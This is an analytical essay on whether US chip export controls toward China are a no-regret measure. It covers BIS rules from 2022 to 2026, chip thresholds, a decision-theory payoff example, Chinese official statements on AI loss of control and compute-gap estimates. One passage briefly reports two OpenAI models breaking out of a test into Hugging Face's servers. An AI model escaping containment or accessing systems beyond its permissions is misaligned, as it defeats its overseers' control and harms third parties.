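# Why semiconductor export controls are not a no-regret measure toward China

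## What the United States restricts, and how the rules have changed since 2022

US semiconductor export controls require companies to get a government licence before sending certain chips, chipmaking tools or related services to China or to Chinese-owned companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues and enforces them. Washington had restricted particular Chinese companies before, but the present system dates from 7 October 2022, when BIS began requiring a licence to sell China chips above a set performance level. Officials defend the controls mainly as a way to hold back China's armed forces and AI developers. Whether they are also a no-regret measure, meaning one that leaves the United States at least as well off whatever the Chinese government intends, is harder to judge and depends partly on what they cover. Their coverage has been both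 expanded and reduced since 2022.

### Chips, memory and tools

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training and running it mostly involve multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. The ordinary processor in a laptop does a few of these calculations at a time. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip first built to draw video games, does many at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia, the American company that dominates this market, later added circuits that do matrix arithmetic and little else.

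Large AI models need more computing power than one GPU can supply. Their needs double every 6 to 10 months, according to estimates cited by Del Sozzo and colleagues, while Nvidia's best datacentre GPUs take about 17 months to double their speed on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI work. Developers make up the difference by connecting more chips, often tens of thousands in a cluster, which divide the work and pass results to one another. "Compute", the processing power that trains and runs AI models, can therefore be roughly measured in chips, and a government that controls chip sales controls much of it.

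The United States restricts three kinds of goods. The first two are finished AI chips and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) inside them, which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor and joined to it by a very wide connection. A processor is idle while it waits for data, and memory has been falling behind. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the speed at which data move between memory and processor doubles only about every 3.3 years. When a finished model is answering users, memory speed often limits how fast it responds.

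The restrictions also cover chipmaking tools. Chip factories print circuits onto silicon with patterned light, and the finest patterns call for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of a very short wavelength. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has not let it ship them to China. Chinese factories can approach the same dimensions with older deep-ultraviolet machines by printing a layer in several passes, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. The tools matter most in the long run, because a country that cannot buy AI chips may still make them if it has the machines.

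Most of Nvidia's advanced chips are made in Taiwan, so rules that applied only to exports from the United States would not cover them. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS also claims authority over foreign-made products whose manufacture depends on American technology or software.

### How a limit works

To restrict "powerful" chips a regulator needs a number. BIS uses one with the name total processing performance, or TPP, which Del Sozzo and colleagues set out as a formula:

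TPP = 2 × M × b

M is the maximum number of multiply-accumulate steps (a multiplication and then an addition) that the chip can in theory perform per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies M by 2 because each step counts as two operations. The term b is the length in bits of the numbers involved. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by b cancels most of that advantage. If a chip's score varies with the length, the highest score counts.

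Nvidia's H200, a chip from 2024, performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is about 2 × 495 × 16, or 15,840. That is more than three times the basic limit of 4,800, in place since October 2022, so an exporter needs a licence to sell one to a Chinese customer.

A licence requirement still allows exports that BIS approves, so its effect depends largely on how BIS reviews applications. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS starts from refusal and few exporters bother to apply, while "case-by-case review" gives an application a real chance. Several of the most important changes since 2022 have each moved a group of chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review without changing the technical limit.

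### From the first rule to the H20

The first version of the rules, issued in October 2022, controlled a chip only if it had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. Nvidia soon released the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with basically the same processors but slower links, and sold them legally.

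The same package also restricted chip factories in China. According to BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), suppliers needed a licence to equip any plant there that made advanced logic chips (16 or 14 nanometres and below, with three-dimensional transistors), working memory of 18 nanometres or less, or storage memory with 128 layers or more. Licence applications for Chinese-owned plants faced a presumption of denial, while BIS reviewed those for multinationals' plants case by case. BIS also barred American companies and citizens, including engineers, from helping the restricted plants without a licence.

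A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed the gap that the A800 and H800 had used. It dropped the condition about links, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip. It also added a measure of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip, to stop designers from offering smaller chips that customers could buy in greater numbers. A lower band of limits covered some weaker chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, below the 2,400 and 3.2 at which the lower band began.

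The H20's total processing performance (TPP) was only about 15% of the H200's, but Nvidia gave it plenty of fast memory, so it ran finished models considerably better than its TPP suggested. In December 2024 BIS issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*, which extended controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools. Del Sozzo and colleagues read the memory limit, 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, as leaving the older HBM2 generation unrestricted and restricting nearly everything newer. Memory already packaged with a processor falls under the chip limits instead.

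Up to this point, every change had tightened the controls. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration published its most ambitious measure, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, with exemptions for close allies and tiers for everyone else, and controlled the trained weights of certain closed AI models for the first time. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, but that month the Trump administration announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

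The press release left the law unclear for a year and a half. The Diffusion Rule had moved an older licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China into a different part of the regulations, and exporters began to ask whether that requirement had ended with the rule. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) reports that on 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, held that the press release was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress. On 31 May, BIS published guidance stating that the older requirement still applied, so exporters need a licence for any customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the customer is located.

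Meanwhile, the government had reversed its position on the H20 twice. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the chip would need a licence because of its memory and interconnect bandwidth, and sales stopped. In July it told Nvidia that it would grant licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025 the US government went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, about six and a half times as powerful as the H20 by TPP, to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the Treasury. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the terms on 15 January 2026. BIS now reviews applications to sell to buyers in China or Macau case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The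 H200 has a TPP of 15,840 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, the other chip that BIS names, has a TPP of roughly 20,900 and a bandwidth of roughly 6,000, so whoever drew up the limits probably had these two chips in mind.

In return, the exporter has to certify that it meets several conditions. The best-known one caps the processing power shipped to China and Macau in any one chip model at 50% of what the maker has shipped to American customers in the same model. The count runs from the chip's first sale in the United States to the date of the application. An older chip that sold very well at home therefore has a large allowance for China, even after American buyers have moved on to something better.

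Two conditions protect American buyers more directly. The exports may not delay any US customer's order for the exporter's advanced chips, and they may not use factory capacity that would otherwise have made similar or better chips for the United States. Other conditions concern the buyer and how the chips are used. The chips may not serve a military, intelligence or weapons purpose, and the buyer must describe its physical security and its procedures for screening customers. If the buyer rents out the computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Unless BIS agrees, the buyer may not share the weights of a model trained on the chips with anyone not named in the application.

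Before each shipment, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test the chips there, though it may test a sample from each batch. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

The relaxation applies only to shipments from the United States to users located in China or Macau. The presumption of denial stayed in place for Chinese companies' subsidiaries in third countries. Under the January text, a Chinese cloud company had some chance of getting a licence for H200s to put in Guizhou, but almost none for the same chips in Malaysia. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year, though few H200s reached China in the months that followed.

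Del Sozzo and colleagues compare the B300, the strongest chip Nvidia sells in the United States, with the strongest chip it may export under the controls. When that was the H20, the B300 had 23.6 times its TPP. Approval of the H200 cut the ratio to 3.54, the same as it would be under the original 2022 rule. These ratios compare the theoretical peak performance of single chips and leave out memory and, more importantly, how many chips each side can get, but they are good enough to show how far the policy reversed. A Chinese company could lawfully buy a chip with the H200's TPP (the H800) in the summer of 2023, but not by the end of that year. Since January 2026, it can do so again if BIS approves.

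### Rented chips

All these rules concerned the movement of goods. A Chinese developer could instead rent computing power from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS concluded in a January 2009 opinion that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014. The practice, known as remote access, therefore stayed lawful through every tightening from 2022 to 2024.

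That changed in November 2026. Accounts differ on the date because the agency's press release is dated 15 November, but BIS filed the text for public inspection on 16 November and the rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the Federal Register, the government's official journal, published the rule on 19 November.

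The official text, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), contains two new licence requirements, one of which covers large-scale rental. Anyone who ships advanced AI chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the data centre will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will review applications case by case. A data centre that takes on such customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving them must obtain one by 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, or "face future export restrictions".

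The rules define "significant" as more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. That is about 760 H200s or 215 of the newer B300s, far fewer than it takes to train a leading model. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster point out that the limit applies across "linked" data centres, so an operator cannot stay under it by spreading one customer over several connected sites. BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, saying they do not pose the same threat.

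Under the other requirement, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that the chips will end up with someone else. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and raised the possibility of import restrictions against them. BIS also tightened the checks that chip factories must make on designers from restricted countries and, eighteen months after the press release, formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster call some of the agency's claims about the legal status of earlier deals between data centres and Chinese customers "contestable". China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S.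 Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026).

The Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, wrote the rule and directed its release, according to BIS's announcement (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The rule is interim and open to public comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change it.

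Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls, despite interruptions. That seems right for tools, memory and rented computing. It is harder to accept for finished chips, because the H200 decision undid most of what BIS had done in 2023, and a Chinese buyer planning three years ahead could reasonably expect the rules either to loosen further or to tighten again.

### What the controls are for

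In 2022 officials talked mostly about China's armed forces and police. BIS said that China used advanced chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of the agency, said his job was to keep technology with military uses from China's military, intelligence and security services. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) again gave China's "military modernization" as the concern. But AI leadership had already come up in 2022, when Thea Kendler, an assistant secretary, noted that China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030.

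By 2026 officials were putting U.S. leadership in AI first among their reasons, and they cited it both for loosening controls and for tightening them. In January BIS justified the sale of more powerful chips to China as necessary to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". In November John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the new restrictions in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) because they would "help protect America's lead in the AI race".

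BIS said in November that its purpose was to make it harder for companies from China and the other embargoed countries to train advanced models on American chips. It listed the dangers of more effective weapons, cyber-espionage and sabotage, the theft of algorithms, and disinformation, all of which a hostile government would pursue deliberately. Neither that list nor the 2022 announcement includes the danger of an AI system escaping its developers' control.

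## What "no-regret" means, and why the answer depends on China's intentions

BIS assumes in its list of dangers that the Chinese government would use advanced AI against the United States. If Beijing's leaders instead fear losing control of AI, Washington might want their help, and holding back their AI industry could make that help harder to get. American officials cannot be sure which is true, so they have good reason to look for measures that work out well in either case.

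To state the no-regret test exactly, write V(m, s) for how well the United States does if it takes measure m and China's government is of type s. The measure is no-regret if

V(m, s) ≥ V(nothing, s) for every plausible s

A measure is not no-regret if it would leave the country that adopts it worse off than doing nothing in even one plausible case. Showing this doesn't require estimating how likely each type of government is, or how large the gains and losses would be. The case does have to be plausible, because any measure would fail against some imaginable government.

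### Where the idea comes from

The term became common in climate policy around 1990, when governments still disagreed about how serious global warming would be. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, later defined it strictly. The IPCC's *No Regrets Options* defines them as cuts in emissions with "negative net costs", because their direct and indirect benefits outweigh what they cost. Insulating a draughty house is a typical example. A short definition on nab.vu, the website of Vanuatu's climate advisory board, describes such measures as "worth doing anyway" because their other benefits, such as cheaper energy and cleaner air, cover the costs even without counting the benefits of slowing climate change.

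The same test applies to export controls. They are a no-regret measure only if their benefits to the United States, excluding any from slowing a hostile China, outweigh the lost sales and diplomatic friction. Those other benefits are very small, because the controls are meant to slow China.

Decision theorists use "regret" in a different sense, and the two are easy to confuse. In 1951 the American statistician Leonard Savage reviewed the work of Abraham Wald, who had studied the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Savage thought this too pessimistic. He proposed comparing each option with the best that one could have done in the same situation:

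regret of m against s = (highest V any option achieves against s) − V(m, s)

Savage's minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. It requires numbers for the outcomes but no probabilities. A no-regret measure can do badly by this rule because, although it never turns out worse than doing nothing, it may turn out far worse than a bolder option.

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the research organisation RAND, applied Savage's idea to long-term planning. It addresses problems where the people involved cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on how the system works. Their method, robust decision making, uses a computer to test each strategy under a very large number of assumptions and record how far it falls short of the best strategy in each case. Analysts then look for a strategy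 whose shortfall stays small across most cases, and for the conditions under which it would fail. Water planners in the American West have since used the method. It is less strict than the no-regret test, because a strategy can fall short in some futures and still count as robust.

Planners also speak of "low-regret" measures. The term has no agreed definition, but they usually mean something that could do a little harm in some cases and much more good in others. A possible example comes from *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) by Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He imagines a technique that makes an AI model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, and argues that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. Sharing it with a hostile China would make Chinese models slightly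 more capable, but the extra safety would probably outweigh that harm.

A measure with positive expected value can still do great harm in some cases. Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so a large loss is acceptable if it is unlikely enough. Most arguments for export controls rely on expected value, whether or not the people making them mention probabilities.

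### Two kinds of government

A racing government puts AI dominance first and would use safety talks only to gain an advantage. It might, for example, promise restraint so that American developers slow down while its own continue. A sincere government fears catastrophic AI risk and would keep a safety agreement if the other side did. It may still compete hard in other ways, such as by subsidising its chipmakers or undercutting American companies on price.

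Controls are useful against a racing government to the extent that they delay it. The delay is worth less if the government is sincere, and the controls may do harm if they push China to build its own chip industry sooner or make its officials less willing to talk. The size of these effects is disputed, but the no-regret test depends only on whether the harm outweighs the benefit.

However, a country can fear AI without having peaceful intentions. A general who expects a war over Taiwan has strong reasons to want AI that follows orders, and could fear losing control of an AI system while buying as many controllable ones as the budget allows. Sheehan similarly assumes that both countries see AI as critical to the contest for supremacy, and that each can act on AI's dangers out of national self-interest.

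Beijing's recent diplomacy fits this mixture. In May 2026 the two governments agreed to pursue "strategic stability". Zongyuan Zoe Liu compared their accounts of the summit in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* and found that they meant different things by the phrase. The Chinese foreign minister tied it to respect for China's "core interests", and President Xi Jinping warned that mishandling Taiwan could lead to "clashes and even conflicts". The American fact sheet did not mention Taiwan.

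China's government might also be sincere about AI risk and still want AI for its armed forces. Controls might on balance help the United States against such a government, because they would slow its military programmes even though they would harm safety diplomacy with it. This possibility strengthens the general case for controls but cannot make them no-regret, because a no-regret measure must do no net harm under any plausible Chinese government, including one that is both sincere and peaceful. To show that controls are no-regret, their defenders would have to show that a sincere and peaceful government is not a serious possibility, or that controls would do no net harm even then.

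### What Chinese officials say about losing control

Chinese leaders have talked about the risk of losing control of AI for several years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, collected examples in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations said that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In November 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons, and in July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI chose these statements as evidence that China wants to coordinate, so they don't show how often officials say the opposite.

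Xi's tone on AI seems to have changed. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes a shift from saying that AI "might go wrong" to saying that it "is going wrong". It cites a speech to scientists on 8 July in which he called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword".

The most striking text is Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"; 青原, 2026), published on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival, and that no country could deal with such risks alone. Eleven days later, the journal's website published a shortened version, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战*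 (求是网, 2026), which kept the sentence about human survival.

According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The post also gives reasons for caution. Some readers may see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy, and Qing Yuan does not call for slowing down. The meaning of the key phrase is also uncertain, since some Chinese readers understand it as a looser "intelligence burst".

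The rest of the essay is harder to interpret. After raising the possibility of human extinction, Qing Yuan suggests that countries start by cooperating on climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, where there is less to argue about. Someone who truly feared extinction might want to start with that risk, but might also settle for easier topics after giving up on the Americans. Qing Yuan also blames "certain countries" for repeated rounds of export controls, which the author says have damaged trust and held up joint work on risk. Both a sincere government and a racing one that wanted more chips would have good reason to publish that complaint.

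The essay has some value as evidence because *Qiushi* is written mainly for Party members, and a government that only wanted to impress foreigners would more naturally do so in speeches abroad. An observer should therefore think it somewhat more likely that the fear is real. The essay is much weaker evidence of whether Beijing would keep an agreement.

Other evidence suggests mixed motives. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), published on the same website in July, the commentator Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) discussed an incident in which two OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Zhong accepted that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk, but blamed American policy for paying too little attention to safety and insisted that refusing to develop AI was certainly not the answer.

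Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute describes a different kind of fear in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of expert comments on the May summit. When the American company Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, Chinese officials first suspected hype or a pretext for shutting China out. Later they worried that American firms would build such tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed. Lee thinks this gives Beijing a real incentive to support rules on misuse and cyberattacks. Beijing also sees AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, as a chance to leap ahead, and she expects it to pursue both guardrails and faster deployment. Officials who think this way fear American AI at least as much as AI in general, and they might stop supporting an agreement once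 China had caught up.

*Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, takes a darker view. It says that the Communist Party treats advanced AI systems as instruments of political control, economic dominance and great-power competition. That comes close to describing a racing government, though a party could treat AI this way and still fear it. Sheehan had already reported in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but remained entangled with geopolitical competition.

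Even the leaders' dealings do little to settle what China intends. After meeting Xi in November 2026, President Trump said that the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs notes that the Chinese record of the meeting is short and adds few details.

Sheehan doubts that Americans can learn much from Chinese assurances alone. He expects more from detailed conversations, which often reveal whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk and worked to guard against it. Such talks could change how likely each type of government seems, but at the end of 2026 an American official would be unwise to rule out either.

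### An example with invented numbers

The differences between the tests are easier to see with numbers. The numbers below are invented, and their size implies nothing about the real controls. They compare four options: doing nothing, improving security at American AI laboratories (to stop theft of models and research), imposing export controls, and doing both. Each payoff measures how much better or worse off the United States is than if it had done nothing while facing the same Chinese government.

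| Option | Payoff if racing | Payoff if sincere | Regret if racing | Regret if sincere | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Better lab security | +2 | +1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Controls | +6 | −4 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Both | +8 | −3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Against a racing government, the best available result is 8, from doing both, so controls alone have a regret of 8 − 6 = 2. Against a sincere government, the best result is 1, from lab security, so controls alone have a regret of 1 − (−4) = 5.

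Lab security is no-regret because it beats doing nothing whether China is racing or sincere. It keeps secrets from a racing China, and if China is sincere, it still protects them from criminals and other governments. Export controls fail the test because their payoff is −4 if China is sincere. Doing both also fails, since the benefits of lab security do not make up for the harm the controls do in that case.

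Savage's rule gives a different answer. The largest regrets are 8, 6, 5 and 4, so the best choice is to do both. The United States could then end up 4 worse off than it might have been, compared with 6 under lab security alone. Under the more pessimistic rule that Wald studied, lab security wins again, because its worst payoff is +1 and the worst payoff from doing both is −3. The payoffs are the same throughout, so anyone who moves from "controls are the wise choice" to "controls are no-regret", or back again, has changed tests.

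### When the controls are worth having

Call the gain from the controls G if China is racing, and the loss L if it is sincere. In the example G is 6 and L is 4. If p is the probability that China is sincere, the expected value of the controls is

(1 − p) × G − p × L

which is positive when

p < G / (G + L)

Here the threshold is 6/10, or 0.6. An official who thinks there is a 50% chance that China is sincere should expect an average gain of 1 from the controls, and one who thinks the chance is 70% should expect an average loss of 1. Two people can therefore agree on every effect of the controls and still disagree about whether to impose them.

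Lab security does not change this threshold because the payoffs in the table are additive. In practice, the payoffs might interact. Slowing China's own developers achieves less if thieves can easily copy American models, so better security could raise G.

Savage's rule, which minimises the largest regret, gives a simpler condition. Once lab security is in place, leaving out the controls risks a regret of G, and adding them risks a regret of L, so the rule favours adding them only if G exceeds L. If L were 7 instead of 4, the rule would favour lab security alone, and the threshold for positive expected value would fall to 6/13, or about 0.46. Although the rule uses no explicit probabilities, with two types of government and these two options it always gives the same answer as assuming that the types are equally likely, so an official who is confident about the government's type would be ignoring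 information by using it.

Another weakness of the rule, which the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954, is that adding an option nobody chooses can change its advice. Suppose the list also included an agreement with no means of checking that China complied, worth −5 against a racing government and +6 against a sincere one. The agreement's largest regret is 13, the worst of all the options. But it raises the best possible result against a sincere government from 1 to 6, so the largest regret is now 9 for doing both and still 6 for lab security alone. The rule therefore switches to recommending lab security alone. Adding the agreement does not change how lab security alone and doing both compare on expected value.

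The table also treats China's type as fixed. Because each column starts from zero, the payoffs cannot reflect the harm from turning a sincere government into a racing one. If the controls did that, L would have to include this harm, which might be larger than everything else in L.

### Is the test too strict?

Nearly every policy has drawbacks in some case, so one could object that the test is useless because almost nothing passes it. Better lab security passes in the example only because its invented payoff against a sincere government is +1. Strict security slows researchers down, costs money and may keep out talented foreigners. If any of these drawbacks were slightly larger, the payoff would be negative.

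Climate policy ran into a similar problem, since a measure that pays for itself should already be under way. The IPCC's *Global, Regional, and National Costs and Ancillary Benefits* explains that no-regret opportunities exist because market or institutional failures keep people from taking them, and that what matters is whether policy can remove those failures cheaply enough. AI companies may underinvest in security for a comparable reason, since much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. Where no such obstacle exists, a supposedly free improvement probably has an overlooked cost.

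The test also ignores the size of gains and losses. If the controls gained 6 against a racing government and lost only 0.1 against a sincere one, they would still fail, although an official would need to be more than 98% sure of China's sincerity before opposing them. Failing the test is therefore a poor reason to drop a measure. Passing it is useful, though, because people who disagree completely about China can then support the same measure. When a measure fails, its supporters have to argue about how likely China is to be sincere and how large the gains and losses would be.

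The other difficulty is choosing the baseline. The definition compares taking a measure with not taking it, which was a natural comparison in September 2022. The controls now exist, and the practical choice is whether to keep, tighten or lift them. With the same invented numbers, lifting them would leave the United States 6 worse off if China is racing and at most 4 better off if China is sincere, so lifting them is not no-regret either. An official who took only no-regret measures would have refused to introduce the controls and would now refuse to lift them.

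The argument over Nvidia's H200 chip in December 2025 was partly about this. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called the decision to allow its sale to China "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argued that strict controls might not work and would needlessly cut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. It relied on the claim that AI progress had plateaued, which the rapid advances of 2026 have disproved. But the lost sales are still a cost to the United States, whichever type of government China has.

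Lifting a measure also doesn't necessarily undo its effects. Chinese chip factories built in response to the controls would not close if the controls ended, and distrust might fade slowly. If 3 of the 4 points of harm were permanent, lifting the controls would recover only 1. An official would then have to be more than 6/7, or about 86%, sure of China's sincerity to favour lifting them, whereas being more than 60% sure would have been enough to oppose introducing them. The gain from the controls can also shrink if China learns to do without American chips. The IPCC's economists met the same problem with climate measures, whose estimated costs were very sensitive to what they assumed would happen without them.

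Savage's version of regret compares each option with the best one available rather than with the policy in force, so it does not depend on the baseline. The values of G and L must still be current, however. For controls that have been in place since 2022, G is what the United States would now lose by lifting them if China is racing, and L is what it could still recover by lifting them if China is sincere.

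## How much time the controls buy

The gain from the controls against a racing government, G, depends on how many months they delay Chinese developers. Newspapers usually report the lead, which is the time a Chinese developer needs to match what an American one can do today. Chinese companies would probably trail even without the controls, because American companies spend far more, so the controls probably account for only part of the lead. Researchers can measure the lead, but they can only estimate how much of it comes from the controls, by reasoning about what Chinese companies would otherwise have bought.

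### From fewer chips to later models

An AI developer uses compute to run experiments, train finished models and answer users. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and users in 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI also estimates that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than the final training of the models it released.

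Researchers usually test a new idea on a small model, then on a larger one, and drop most ideas along the way. With fewer chips, they test fewer ideas each month and take longer to find the good ones. Outsiders rarely see this effect because failed experiments don't lead to products.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is about 16 times its estimate of 4.2 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot released three months later. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger.

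A shortage of chips also limits how many customers a company can serve, and revenue from those customers pays for the next round of chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Low prices in China and the companies' habit of giving models away probably explain part of the gap.

The size of a single training run now seems to matter less than it did. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. China can carry out training runs of that size. Huawei, the country's main designer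 of AI chips, has a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. At a third of their peak speed, its chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about six weeks.

In practice it would take longer. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep training with Western chips whenever they can get them. Even so, a Chinese company that knew which model to train could probably train it. Finding out which model to train takes more compute than training it, which may be why Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

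### How large the compute gap is

Epoch AI has used customs records and domestic production figures to estimate where the world's AI chips have gone. It estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, so the American total is about seven times the Chinese one. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives China about 15% and all other countries besides the United States 10%. That leaves the United States with about 75%, or five times China's share.

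Both ratios may overstate the gap. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, because China publishes little and outside researchers can confirm only some sites. Customs records also show where a chip landed but not who uses it, so a chip in a Malaysian data centre counts as Malaysian even if a Chinese company rents it.

National totals also don't show how much compute any one developer has. Companies other than the leading labs use most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so a government determined to win a race could move chips from uses such as shopping recommendations to research. But China would not have many chips to move. Epoch AI's figures imply that the whole country had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (the unit counts each chip by its speed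 relative to an H100), while OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that a country's total computing power matters more than the quality of its best model, because it affects how widely the country can use AI across its economy. RAND also expected Chinese models to match American ones before the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's measure, they fell slightly short.

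### How far behind the models are

In the most careful public measurement of China's lag in AI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

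p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated each model's ability (θ) and each task's difficulty (δ) by finding the values that best fit the successes and failures of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). It then rescaled the abilities so that 400 points make the odds of success ten times better. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 would succeed about 7% of the time. To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for the American model that DeepSeek V4 most resembled, which was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

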